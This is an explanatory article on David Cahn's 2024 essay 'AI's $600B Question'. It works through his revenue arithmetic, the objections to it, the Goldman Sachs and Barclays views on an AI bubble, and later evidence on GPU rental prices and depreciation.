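# David Cahn's "AI's $600B Question" and the 2024 debate over an AI bubble

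## How the essay reached $600 billion

On 20 June 2024 the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published *AI's $600B Question*, a short essay by David Cahn, one of its partners. Technology companies were spending heavily on data centres for artificial intelligence, and Cahn estimated that customers would eventually have to pay about $600 billion for AI products for the companies to recoup one year of that spending. People had been asking him to update a similar calculation from the previous autumn, and that same week Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in those data centres, had become the most valuable company in the world.

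Cahn was an AI investor himself. Before joining Sequoia, he was a general partner at the investment firm Coatue, where, according to 20VC's *Sequoia Partner, David Cahn* (2025), he led an investment in the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2024) reported that Sequoia was the first firm to back Nvidia, in 1993, and that more than 60% of its investments in 2023 went to AI-focused companies. Cahn expected AI to create a great deal of value. He thought the losses from overbuilding would fall mainly on investors, while founders would gain from cheap computing.

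### Two doublings

Cahn first used the method in September 2023, in *AI's $200B Question*. He started from Nvidia's sales of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models train and run. Using analysts' forecasts, he estimated that those sales would reach $50 billion a year by the end of 2023. This was a run-rate, the revenue of a month or quarter scaled up to a year, and Nvidia had not yet earned $50 billion over any twelve months.

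GPUs need a building and a power supply, so Cahn assumed that every dollar spent on them brought another dollar of cost, for a total of $100 billion. The companies using the chips to sell something (his examples included Starbucks, Tesla and GitHub Copilot) have other expenses and want a profit, so they need to take in more than their computing costs. Cahn assumed a gross margin of 50%, meaning that half of revenue is left after the direct cost of providing the product. With computing costs of $100 billion, revenue must therefore be $200 billion.

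In June 2024 Cahn repeated the steps with a bigger starting number. According to Axios (2024), he expected Nvidia's data centre business to reach an annualised rate of about $150 billion by the final quarter of 2024. Doubling that for the rest of the data centre gives $300 billion, and doubling again for the margin gives $600 billion.

The margin step is a case of a general formula:

revenue = cost / (1 − margin)

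Dividing by one half is the same as doubling, so the calculation looks simpler than it is. For the same data centres at the same $300 billion cost, a 33% margin would lower the required revenue to about $450 billion, and a 75% margin would raise it to $1.2 trillion.

Cahn gave no evidence for the 50% gross margin, which he introduced with "let's assume". Ordinary software can have margins of 80% or 90% because serving one more user costs almost nothing, whereas AI products use GPU time for every user. Apoorv Agrawal, a partner at Altimeter Capital, drew this contrast in a Stanford lecture that 赵 reported in *知名PE合伙人斯坦福授课：AI 时代的钱到底流向了哪里？*, and guessed that AI applications had gross margins between zero and 30%. At 30%, $300 billion of cost would require about $430 billion of revenue. That is an easier target, but companies that met it would have little left for salaries, research or profit.

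### From the requirement to the gap

The $600 billion is what the industry would need to earn. Cahn also estimated how much of it was missing, but few companies disclosed their AI revenue. In 2023 he took Microsoft's own expectation of $10 billion from its AI products and assumed the same amount for Google, Meta and Apple each. He assumed $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was reportedly earning $1 billion a year. These figures add up to $71 billion, which is $129 billion short of the $200 billion needed. Cahn called the gap a "$125B+ hole".

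Cahn called the placeholders "dummy assumptions" and meant them to be generous, but he kept them in 2024. With OpenAI's revenue now at $3.4 billion, the same list comes to about $73 billion, which leaves a gap of about $527 billion. Cahn rounded the gap to $500 billion after allowing for "a few more companies", which he did not name. Five more at $5 billion each would roughly account for the difference. The requirement tripled while the gap quadrupled, because the assumed revenue had grown only from about $75 billion to $100 billion. A year later, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, Cahn wrote that his estimates for the big technology companies had probably been too high.

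Deciding what counts as AI revenue is a harder problem than the size of the placeholders. Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the rival venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), raised it against the 2023 essay in a thread that Ben's Bites' *a16z investor* summarised. He pointed out that companies spend more than $200 billion a year on networking equipment, yet nobody looks for $800 billion of "networking software" revenue to justify it. Google uses its network to sell advertisements, and the return appears as advertising revenue. If AI improves ad targeting, the return on AI will also appear as advertising revenue, and a count of revenue from AI products will miss it. This is a fair objection to the gap but a weaker one to the requirement, because companies still have to earn the money from some source.

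### Lifetime revenue and annual revenue

The most common misreading of the essay is to treat $600 billion as an annual figure. Tom's Hardware does this in its headline, *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year*, though the article otherwise follows Cahn's steps correctly. Fortune made a different mistake by using $600 billion for the gap, which was $500 billion by Cahn's figures.

Cahn calculated the revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over their whole working life. In 2023 he called this "lifetime revenue". The phrase does not appear in the main text of the 2024 essay, so the confusion is understandable.

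If the chips last five years and bring in the same revenue each year, one year's purchases must generate $600 billion over five years, or $120 billion a year. If companies buy the same quantity every year, the annual requirement rises to $240 billion in the second year, when two sets of chips are in use, and to $600 billion in the fifth. It then stays there, because each new set replaces an old one. The headline figure therefore did not describe 2024, but it would be accurate after five years of level spending.

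While spending is growing fast, the annual requirement lags a long way behind. If purchases had doubled every year on the way to the $600 billion level, the five sets in use would need $120 billion, $60 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion and $7.5 billion, or about $233 billion a year in all. (Five years is itself a contested assumption, and a later section takes it up.)

Cahn calculated the $500 billion gap by subtracting one year of revenue, $100 billion, from the $600 billion that a year's chip purchases would have to bring in over their lifetime. The subtraction works if companies keep buying at the same level, because they would then need $600 billion each year and receive $100 billion. Cahn wrote that the gap needed filling "for each year of CapEx at today's levels", where capex means capital expenditure, the money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. For a single year's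 purchases, the gap would be only $100 billion, since five years of revenue would total $500 billion, but that revenue would also have to pay for the chips bought in every other year. The $500 billion is best understood as the shortfall if spending held steady and revenue never grew past his placeholder figures.

### Objections to the arithmetic

Cahn's first critics challenged his doubling for data centre costs, which was easy to dispute because in 2023 he had described the second dollar as the cost of energy. Appenzeller put electricity at about $0.15 over five years for each $1 of hardware, and later figures support him. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Over five years, total operating costs, including electricity, come to about 12 cents per dollar of initial investment.

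Cahn replied in a footnote to the 2024 essay that he had "summarized" the other costs as energy, and he kept the number. He cited page 14 of NVIDIA's *Investor Presentation* (2023), from an October analyst day held shortly after his first essay. A chart on that page shows the cost of 16,000 GPUs over four years, about $1 billion, divided into GPU computing, networking, and building and operating the facility. Cahn read the GPU part as half. The page gives no figures for the three parts, so readers have to estimate their shares from the drawing.

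Even if Cahn read the chart correctly, it does not quite fit his use of it. He doubled Nvidia's data centre revenue, which includes networking equipment as well as GPUs. If GPUs alone are half the cost, GPUs and networking together are more than half, so the multiplier should be somewhat under two.

Later estimates are consistent with this. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership in Epoch AI's model. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI puts computing hardware at $30 billion of the $44 billion capital cost per gigawatt of server power, or 68%. The broker Bernstein attributes $3.4 million of the $5.9 million cost of a rack to computing hardware, or 58%, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). These shares include parts and assembly from companies other than Nvidia, so Nvidia's share must be lower. The table applies three possible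 shares to Cahn's $150 billion.

| Nvidia's share of total cost | Requirement at 33% margin | At 50% margin | At 75% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Cahn's assumption) | $450 billion | $600 billion | $1,200 billion |
| 60% | $375 billion | $500 billion | $1,000 billion |
| 68% | $330 billion | $440 billion | $880 billion |

The critics challenged the one of the two assumptions that affects the answer less. Varying Nvidia's share across the full range of these estimates lowers the answer by about a quarter, while the choice of margin can more than double it.

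The cloud provider's profit is probably a larger omission, and it works in the opposite direction. Most companies that sell AI products rent their computing from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. Cahn acknowledged in 2023 that he had left out the provider's profit and that including it would raise the total. The 2024 essay again assigns the 50% margin to the business renting the chips. Yet the Nvidia page he cites for his cost assumption also includes a figure for the provider's revenue. The $1 billion of infrastructure could earn about $2.5 billion in rent over four years, a margin of 60%.

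Nvidia repeated the pitch in May 2024, when it said cloud providers could earn $5 over four years for every $1 spent on its hardware (quoted by the venture investor Tunguz, 2024). This matches the 2023 claim if GPUs are half the total cost, since $1 of GPUs and $1 of everything else would then bring in $5 of rent. On $150 billion of Nvidia sales, that makes $750 billion in rent, and $1.5 trillion once the companies paying the rent have earned their own 50% margin. These totals rest on a sales pitch, so they are not reliable forecasts. The 2023 version also does not quite add up, because 16,000 GPUs rented around the clock for four years at the stated $4 an hour would earn at most $2.3 billion. Still, Cahn's total is too low to include cloud profits close to those Nvidia advertised.

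In July 2026, Cahn (2026) described both doublings differently in *AI's $1.5T Question*. He wrote that doubling Nvidia's revenue gives total data centre capex, which would exclude operating costs. He also spread the 50% margin "across the hyperscaler and the AI product company", where hyperscalers are the handful of companies that run the largest-scale data centres. The multiplier was still four, but it now covered different things. If the two companies have equal margins, each can keep only about 29% of its revenue for the combined margin to be 50%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5. If each kept 50%, the multiplier would be eight. Cahn calls the method "napkin math", and it is more useful as a fixed measure for comparing years than as a model of any company's costs. He expects it to undercount increasingly because companies are buying more AI chips from suppliers other than Nvidia and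 paying more for memory, so even those comparisons are becoming less reliable.

Cahn also left out the cost of capital. His calculation counts a dollar of revenue in year five the same as a dollar today, though the data centre's owner had to put up most of the money at the start. An investor who put up $300 billion and wanted a 10% annual return would need about $79 billion a year for five years, or $396 billion in total. Adding the 50% margin raises the required revenue to about $790 billion. That figure is somewhat too high, because part of the $300 billion is running costs that fall due later. Epoch AI's data centre model does include a capital charge, equal to 24 cents a year for each dollar of servers and networking.

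Tunguz later included borrowing costs and calculated that $431 billion of AI capex would need $180 billion of revenue a year to pay back over five years, at 5% interest and a 60% gross margin. Cahn's method gives about $172 billion a year for the same capex. The results are close partly by luck, because the two methods treat gross margin differently. Tunguz's figures imply that gross margin repays the capex, so a higher margin reduces the revenue needed, whereas Cahn treats the capex as a cost and adds the margin on top, so a higher margin increases it. Ignoring interest, the methods give the same result at a 50% margin, but at 75%, $300 billion of spending requires $1.2 trillion of revenue by Cahn's method and $400 billion by Tunguz's.

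The $150 billion was a forecast. Cahn's earlier forecast had proved cautious. He had assumed $50 billion a year, but NVIDIA (2023) reported data centre revenue of $14.51 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2023, an annual pace of $58 billion. His June 2024 forecast was further above current sales. Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's data centre revenue for its previous financial year at $47.5 billion, and its sales of data centre GPUs in the quarter to April 2024 at about $19 billion. Multiplying the full-year figure by four gives $190 billion. Annualising the April quarter first gives roughly $300 billion, half the number in Cahn's title.

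## The sceptics and the optimists in mid-2024

Cahn's calculation sets a target for AI revenue. In the summer of 2024, people disagreed about whether companies would reach it and who would lose money if they didn't, but they were often answering different questions. Some doubted that AI could do enough useful work to earn so much. Cahn expected AI to be very useful, but thought that many of the people paying for data centres would lose money anyway.

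### Cahn's winners and losers

Critics of the 2023 essay had told Cahn that buying GPUs was like building railways: the trains come eventually, and so do the farm exports and the shopping malls. His reply in June 2024, on Sequoia Capital's website, was that he agreed. Railways were useful, and a lot of the people who financed them still lost their money. He took this from a history of technology investing, *Engines That Move Markets*, and drew the lesson that in a speculative frenzy it is hard to pick the winners and much easier to pick the losers. In the case of railways, the losers were the canals. (He also thought GPU owners were worse placed than railway owners, because they have less power over prices and their equipment ages faster, which the next section examines.)

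Cahn expected the frenzy to end once the big cloud companies had stockpiled enough GPUs for demand to fall. In late 2023 startups had been calling venture capitalists to ask for help getting GPUs. By June 2024 most people he spoke to could get them after a reasonable wait, yet the cloud companies kept buying, and he thought they were stockpiling. He expected one last surge of buying when Nvidia released its next chip, the B100, before demand fell. He didn't say when that fall would come.

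Cahn blamed the hoarding of GPUs partly on a "delusion" that had spread from Silicon Valley to the rest of the world. People believed that they would all get rich quickly because "AGI is coming tomorrow", and that GPUs were the only resource worth owning. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. The timing matters because an AI that could do most office work would close a $500 billion gap fairly fast. Cahn wrote that the road would be long, but he offered no evidence about how quickly AI was improving.

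Cahn expected founders to gain from lower GPU rents. A startup that spends $50 on computing for every $100 of revenue has a gross margin of 50%, and if rents halve, its margin rises to 75%. That only works if the startup can maintain its prices when its competitors' computing costs fall too. Cahn seems to have accepted this. According to a summary of a podcast interview that August, 20VC's *Sequoia's David Cahn on AI's $600BN Question* (2024), he thought AI features would earn nothing in markets without barriers to entry. So the winners in his account are founders with some protection from competition, and customers in general.

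### Why rivals kept spending

The companies doing most of the buying were rich and experienced, so their spending needs an explanation. Cahn took up the question in Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, which appeared by late July. He asked readers to imagine controlling the only AI company in the world and knowing that AI will matter as much as the internet. Someone in that position would build slowly. They would wait for some revenue, see how the liquid cooling performed, and change the next data centre to suit the next generation of models. Cahn called the debate over AI spending one "about speed, not about magnitude". Someone can therefore believe in AI completely and still think companies are building too fast.

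In his view, the companies were hurrying because they were competing with each other. Microsoft, Amazon and Google share most of a cloud computing market that he put at $250 billion, and each sees AI as both a threat to its customer base and a chance to win customers from the others. When one raises its spending, the others have a reason to match it. Land, power and skilled labour are scarce, so a company that waits may lose them to a rival. The 20VC summary describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all held back.

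Cahn allowed that overbuilding "may be perfectly rational", because only companies that can survive big write-offs can stay in such a race, and heavy spending keeps the others out. That may be true for Microsoft, but it is less comforting for anyone who owns stock in all three companies, as ordinary index fund investors do, because the three can spend enormous sums and end up with about the same market shares they started with.

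The argument also complicates Cahn's sums. If Google builds data centres partly to keep its existing cloud customers, some of the return is revenue it would otherwise have lost. That is a real return for Google, but it isn't new AI revenue, so it doesn't help fill Cahn's $500 billion hole.

Cahn's later essay *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War* described the big technology companies as "risk-absorbers" that take on the danger of weak demand so that their suppliers don't have to. By 2026 he was on the Big Technology Podcast discussing the pursuit of AGI, which he had called a delusion in 2024, as a reason companies keep spending.

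### Goldman's two sceptics

Five days after Cahn's essay, the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI: too much spend, too little benefit?*, a report on whether about $1 trillion of expected spending on data centres, chips and the power grid would ever pay off. Nathan and Grimberg (2024) treated the question as open and put it to two sceptics and three optimists, among others.

Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" He said earlier technologies succeeded because they were cheap. Amazon, for example, could undercut Barnes & Noble from the start because it had no shops to run. AI, by contrast, was replacing low-wage work with very expensive machinery, he argued. His team had found that AI could update the figures in its company models faster than a person could, but at six times the cost.

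Covello thought that people who expected AI to get cheaper, as technology usually does, had forgotten that competition drives prices down. Intel's chips improved and fell in price because competitors such as AMD forced Intel to keep up, whereas Nvidia had no serious rival in AI chips, and competitors had failed for ten years to displace it. He pointed to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, whose prices had risen over twenty years from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions in some cases.

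Covello also doubted that AI could do the complex work that would justify its price. He said even simple summaries were often nonsense, and he struggled to believe that a model trained on historical data would ever handle exceptions and nuance as people do. If AI did make a company more efficient, he argued, its competitors would buy the same tools and the savings would go to customers as lower prices.

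That last step is close to Cahn's view that users gain but investors don't. The two men held nearly opposite views on costs. Covello feared that AI computing would stay too expensive, while Cahn thought it would become too cheap for its sellers. Both could be right, since Covello meant the price of Nvidia's chips and Cahn meant the rent that a data centre can charge for them. Data centre owners would fare worst if the chips were expensive and the rent was low.

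The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to total US output over ten years. He made the estimate in the following steps.

1. AI, including computer vision, could change about 20% of the tasks in the economy, weighted by their value.
2. Companies could profitably automate about 23% of those tasks within ten years. Since 23% of 20% is 4.6%, AI would affect 4.6% of all tasks.
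3. On those tasks AI would save about 27% of labour costs, the average from two studies.
4. Labour is only one of the costs of production, so the saving has to shrink before it applies to the whole economy. Acemoglu arrived at a rise in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, of at most 0.66%.
5. Some tasks are harder for AI to learn. Allowing for them brings the rise down to 0.53%.
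6. Automation also attracts investment in equipment, which lifts GDP by more than productivity, to about 0.9% over the decade.

The second step affects the result most, and it is also the weakest. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, but Acemoglu applied it to every kind of AI. Language models may have quite different costs. In the third step, he left out a study in which programmers using GitHub Copilot saved 56%, on the grounds that the task was so simple. That seems reasonable, though it also lowers his estimate.

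Acemoglu was less hostile to AI than Covello was. He said he disagreed with the optimists more about timing than about the technology's eventual promise, and that he had no strong view on how much of the investment would be wasted. But he expected few if any transformative changes within ten years, and he thought it took a big leap of faith to believe that predicting the next word would lead to human-like intelligence. Cahn's argument doesn't depend on these doubts, because investors could lose money even if AI transformed the economy as soon as the optimists expected.

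### Goldman's three optimists

Joseph Briggs, a senior economist at Goldman, used much the same method as Acemoglu but estimated far larger gains. He expected AI to automate 25% of all work tasks once companies had fully adopted it, raising total factor productivity by 9.2% and GDP by 15%. Allowing for slow adoption, he forecast a GDP gain of 6.1% by 2034. Nathan and Grimberg include his breakdown of the 8.7-percentage-point gap between his productivity estimate and Acemoglu's.

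| Reason Briggs's estimate is higher | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| He includes tasks that Acemoglu thought too costly to automate within ten years | 4.3 |
| Displaced workers move to other jobs, and AI creates new tasks | 2.4 |
| AI saves more on each task | 0.9 |
| Workers who keep their jobs produce more | 0.8 |
| AI can affect more tasks to begin with | 0.3 |

Briggs and Acemoglu disagreed partly about cost. Briggs accepted that many tasks were too expensive to automate in 2024 and might still be in ten years, but he expected costs to fall, as they usually do with new technology. Historical evidence supported his view that technology also creates new tasks. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu replied that such effects are "not a law of nature".

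These forecasts can be compared only loosely with Cahn's target of $600 billion a year. US GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024, so Acemoglu's 0.9% would be worth roughly $260 billion a year and Briggs's 6.1% about $1.8 trillion. Companies that sell AI would collect only part of that. Cahn's target looks out of reach under Acemoglu's forecast without a great deal of revenue from abroad or from displacing other products, while under Briggs's it would take about a third of the US gain. But Briggs forecast that gain by 2034, and he expected adoption to stay too low for large effects over the next few years. A company that bought its chips in 2024 needed customers well before then, so the investors Cahn wrote about could lose money even if Briggs was right.

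Eric Sheridan, who covered internet companies for the bank, thought people were frightened by big numbers. He compared capex with the revenue of the companies doing the spending. Cloud companies were putting over 30% of their cloud revenue into capex, and he found that the ratio for the technology industry as a whole was similar to that in earlier investment cycles. This is good evidence that the companies could afford the spending, but not that they would earn it back, because the revenue in his ratio comes mostly from businesses that existed before the AI boom.

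Sheridan's account of the internet's history is also a problem for the optimists. The Netscape browser came out in the mid-1990s and the stock market peaked in March 2000, but he says the return on capital turned positive only around 2010. Although the internet's promoters were right about the technology, someone who invested at the peak waited about a decade for a positive return.

Kash Rangan, the software analyst, argued that the AI boom was led by established companies with cheap capital, enormous customer bases and finance chiefs who would slow spending if returns disappointed. He said the companies that led the boom of the late 1990s had neither the money nor the knowledge to succeed. Rangan also thought Covello was wrong about costs. A Sun Microsystems server cost $64,000 in 1997, and within three years cheaper chips and free software could do its job for a fiftieth of the price. Covello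 had used the same server to argue the opposite, saying that the internet needed far fewer of these machines than AI needs of its expensive chips.

Rich builders make a wave of bankruptcies less likely, but their wealth doesn't make the data centres profitable. They may not slow their spending either, because, as Cahn had already argued, a company that stops alone loses the market to its rivals. Covello also expected the spending to continue as long as corporate profits held up, and he advised investors to keep their shares in chip makers, utilities and the hyperscalers while it did.

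Both camps also set similar deadlines. Covello thought enthusiasm might fade if important uses did not appear within 12 to 18 months. Sheridan said he could become more worried if widely used consumer products did not emerge in 6 to 18 months. Soon afterwards Brook Dane, a fund manager in Goldman Sachs's asset management arm who was confident the boom was real, gave it a year to a year and a half. If AI ended up doing only coding and customer service, he said, "we're massively overspending on this".

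### Appenzeller and Pichai

Guido Appenzeller answered the 2023 essay in a thread that Ben's Bites summarised. Part of his argument was that the world spends about $5 trillion a year on information technology and that AI will become a component of every product that contains software. GPU spending of $50 billion is 1% of that $5 trillion.

The comparison slightly favors Appenzeller's side, because customers have to cover more than the GPUs. In 2023 Cahn said AI needed $200 billion of revenue, which was 4% of IT spending. By 2024 his figure was $600 billion, or 12%. AI could still reach that share if it ends up in everything, but the share is no longer negligible. The $5 trillion was also already going to other things, so either budgets have to grow or AI has to replace some of that spending. Appenzeller's argument works best against people who think the market is too small. Cahn expected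 a large market but doubted that the first investors would profit from it, and the size of IT budgets doesn't show whether they will.

Some evidence supported Appenzeller's other point, that AI revenue would appear under other headings. Dane had spoken to the finance chief of a hyperscaler that used GPUs to recommend content. Better recommendations kept people on its platforms for longer, so it could show them more advertisements, and the finance chief said the returns were very good. But Dane reported no figures, and a finance chief has a reason to describe returns favourably to an investor.

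On 23 July Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, defended the spending. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Alphabet's capital investment in the second quarter was $13.2 billion, up 91% from a year earlier. Ross Sandler, an analyst at Barclays, asked whether the industry was heading for too much capacity in 2025. According to the transcript, Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us". He added that if Alphabet built too much, the equipment would have a long useful life and the company could use it across Search, YouTube and its cloud business.

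The first half of this is a sound way to decide under uncertainty. Say there is a probability p that demand for AI is strong. A company that holds back loses L if demand is strong, and a company that builds loses C if it is weak. Building is the better bet when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If L is ten times C, building makes sense whenever p is above about 9%. A board could therefore approve the data centres while thinking that they would probably lose money. This means Pichai could be right about Alphabet even if Cahn was right about the industry. According to the 20VC summary, Cahn took remarks like Pichai's as a concession that the spending was speculative. They do disagree about the second half of Pichai's remark, because Cahn denied that GPUs have a long useful life.

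### One bubble story

Sandler and his colleagues at Barclays had recently published a note called "Cloud AI Capex: FOMO or Field-Of-Dreams?" (FOMO is the fear of missing out). According to Tech Brew's *Investors are starting to seriously fret about an AI bubble*, they wrote, "We are leaning FOMO," and expected "someone to flinch next year".

The note is best known for comparing AI capex with cloud revenue. Analysts expected $167 billion of AI capex from 2023 to 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *"AI splurges" are due to the big players' fear of missing out*, and Barclays calculated that this could support 12,000 products on the scale of ChatGPT. The note compared that spending with $20 billion of extra cloud revenue by 2026, but the first figure covers four years and the second appears to cover one. NZ Herald gave a fairer comparison from the same note, with about $60 billion a year of spending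 against $20 billion a year of revenue.

The 12,000 figure also depends on how heavily people use each product. Barclays described an AI company that had about one six-hundredth as many users as Google Search but handled nearly a fifth as many requests, or some 120 times as many per user. If other AI products were used that heavily, the same data centres would support far fewer of them. And Barclays was optimistic about AI in the long run and about Nvidia for the next few years.

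By mid-July journalists were covering Cahn, Covello and Barclays as one story. Axios' *Wall Street fears AI cash bonfire* (2024) quoted Covello on overbuilding, then said that Cahn "similarly cautions" against the get-rich-quick delusion. Tech Brew also grouped the three documents together. Cahn, Covello and Barclays were all worried about missing revenue, and Cahn had partly invited the comparison, since the line under his headline said that "the AI bubble is reaching a tipping point".

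But the dollar figures in the story measured different things. Goldman's $1 trillion covered several years and included the power grid. Barclays's $167 billion covered four years, while Cahn counted $300 billion of data centre costs for one year's chips. The NZ Herald also turned his $600 billion into revenue the industry would need every year.

These three articles left out Briggs, Sheridan and Rangan, who were also in the Goldman report, and Covello's advice to investors to hold on to their AI infrastructure shares. Goldman's economists were still hopeful about AI, and Briggs defended that view a few pages before Covello's interview. NZ Herald made it look as if the bank had changed its mind by contrasting Covello's doubts with a more hopeful Goldman report from a year earlier. Some commentary exaggerated the scepticism further. In Futurum Group's *Sequoia/A16Z/Goldman Rain On The AI Parade*,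 a speaker paraphrased Goldman as saying that no application of generative AI delivered any value, and the title put Appenzeller's firm among the sceptics.

The coverage also blurred the difference between a bad investment and a useless technology. NZ Herald quoted the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla as an optimist, but he said that investors might well lose money in an AI bubble while the technology kept growing, just as internet traffic never fell when dot-com shares did. Cahn had written much the same thing a month earlier.

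## Whether chips and computing hold their value

Investors who build too early can still profit if what they built is valuable when customers arrive, as railway track is. In his essay for Sequoia Capital, Cahn doubted that data centres would be, because their owners have weak pricing power and chips lose value quickly.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author took a similar view in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. They said GPUs make up 70% of capex and are worthless after three years, while the buildings and power equipment last for decades. If they were right, a data center whose customers arrived late would still have a usable building and power equipment, but it would need new GPUs.

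### Pricing power

Cahn compared GPU owners with the owner of a railway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Only so many lines can be built on that route, so the railway's owner has something close to a monopoly. GPU owners have less control over prices because they sell computing by the hour, and an hour on one company's H100 (Nvidia's main AI chip when Cahn wrote) is much like an hour on another's. A few large companies dominate ordinary cloud computing, but new suppliers were still entering AI computing in large numbers. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, put the number of entrants at more than 300.

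Competition is especially hard on businesses that spend heavily at the start and very little afterwards. An airline will sell the last seats on a flight for little more than the cost of carrying another passenger, because empty seats earn nothing, and GPU owners face a similar choice. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, estimates that an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage, and about $0.40 an hour to run. An owner who rents it out 70% of the time needs about $1.70 an hour to recover the purchase price over five years. But after buying the chip, the owner is better off accepting any rent above $0.40 than leaving it idle, so in a glut rents could fall far below $1.70.

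SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the best record of GPU rental prices by date. SemiAnalysis is a chip research firm that also helps AI companies find GPUs to rent.

| Period | H100 composite index, per hour | H100 one-year contract, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October to December 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April to June 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
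| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The composite combines a survey of contracts with prices from many clouds, giving the largest clouds the most weight. The contract column shows the middle half of the prices in that survey. It is the better guide to what owners earn, because customers rent most GPUs on contracts of six months or longer and may not pay the posted prices.

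Cahn looked right until October 2025, by which time the midpoint of the contract range had fallen 28%, from $2.35 to $1.70, though that was still about four times the running cost. By March 2026 the midpoint was back at $2.35, where it had been when he published the essay.

Later figures for H100 rental prices vary by source. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the price on the trading platform Ornn was $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up 22% in a month. By 1 October, Ornn's index had fallen to $2.92, according to CloudZero. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. SemiAnalysis's composite was $2.75 in mid-September, 42% below its level in the spring of 2024. These figures shouldn't be treated as a single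 series, but none of them looks like a collapse in 2026.

The large cloud providers also seem to have had more pricing power than Cahn allowed. The blog post *Depreciation* (2025) quotes an analysis by Bryce Elder, who found that prices at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had hardly changed, while lower prices at smaller rivals brought the average down. Cahn's description fits the smaller companies much better.

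By 2026 even the newer suppliers could set terms. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that sellers were getting bigger prepayments and longer contracts, and that some could choose the start date. Nebius, one of the newer suppliers, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% from 1 October, as Scott (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal. Suppliers therefore have some pricing power, but it comes from the shortage. Cahn's argument was about the number of competitors, which the shortage has not reduced, so his prediction still applies if supply catches up.

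The airline comparison is imperfect because an airline can't sell its seats five years ahead. AI companies now sign contracts for four or five years, and these make up a large part of the smaller clouds' business. If rents collapsed in 2028, an AI company under contract would keep paying its cloud the old, higher price for as long as it could.

### The shortage and the stockpiles

Cahn's claim that the GPU shortage had ended remained true for about a year and a half. Rental prices fell throughout that time, and SemiAnalysis describes a market before late 2025 in which suppliers had far more GPUs available and undercut each other to keep them in use.

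The shortage returned in early 2026. From February no on-demand H100s were available, and half the suppliers that SemiAnalysis asked for a small cluster of H100s or similar chips had nothing left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis attributes the rush to coding agents, image and video generation, and the spread of open models. Memory prices also rose so sharply that some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. Cahn had expected another shortage in late 2024, with customers seeking Nvidia's B100 on its release, but in 2026 they wanted older chips as well.

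Cahn's claim about growing stockpiles was weaker from the start. He cited record capex and Nvidia's sales, about half of which went to large cloud companies, including about 22% to Microsoft. Those figures show that the companies were buying a lot of GPUs, but he gave no figures for idle chips, which he would have needed to show hoarding. The closest thing to support for his claim is the spare capacity SemiAnalysis describes, but that was in the rental market, and customers had taken most of it by the end of February 2026.

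Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, gave the opposite account in an interview reported by 董, in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”*. He said that buyers now pay for almost every GPU before it exists, unlike the "dark fibre" of the dot-com years, cable that companies buried on speculation and left unused. He was promoting a new fund for AI infrastructure at the time. Advance sales are also weaker evidence than he implies, since a company can order chips early and still have too many. Full order books combined with high rents are stronger evidence against a glut.

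### What a better chip does to an old one

Cahn's second reason was that chips keep improving and track does not. He expected the B100 to perform 2.5 times as well as the H100 for 25% more money:

2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2

A dollar spent on the B100 buys twice the performance of a dollar spent on the H100, so the H100's price would have to fall by half to compete on purchase price alone. If Nvidia doubled performance per dollar every two years, a chip would be worth 50% of its original price after two years and 25% after four. If it doubled performance per dollar every year, the chip would be worth 25% after two years and about 6% after four. Nvidia has moved from releasing a new AI chip every two years to releasing one every year, but each may not be such a large improvement.

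Running costs lower the old chip's value further. By Zeoli's estimates, an H100 costs $40,000 to buy and about $12,000 to run for five years. If a B100 costs $50,000 and twice as much to run, its five-year total is about $74,500. It does the work of two and a half H100s, so each H100's worth of work costs $29,800. To match that, a buyer could pay only about $17,500 for an H100, or 44% of its original price, after allowing for its running costs.

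But Cahn's comparison assumes that the buyer can get a B100. In September 2026, according to 정, the H100 rented for $3.28 and the B200, a close relative of the B100, for $6.75. If the B200 does 2.5 times as much work, customers were paying $3.28 on the H100 for work that would have cost $2.70 on the B200. 정 attributes this to companies that could not get enough of the newer chips.

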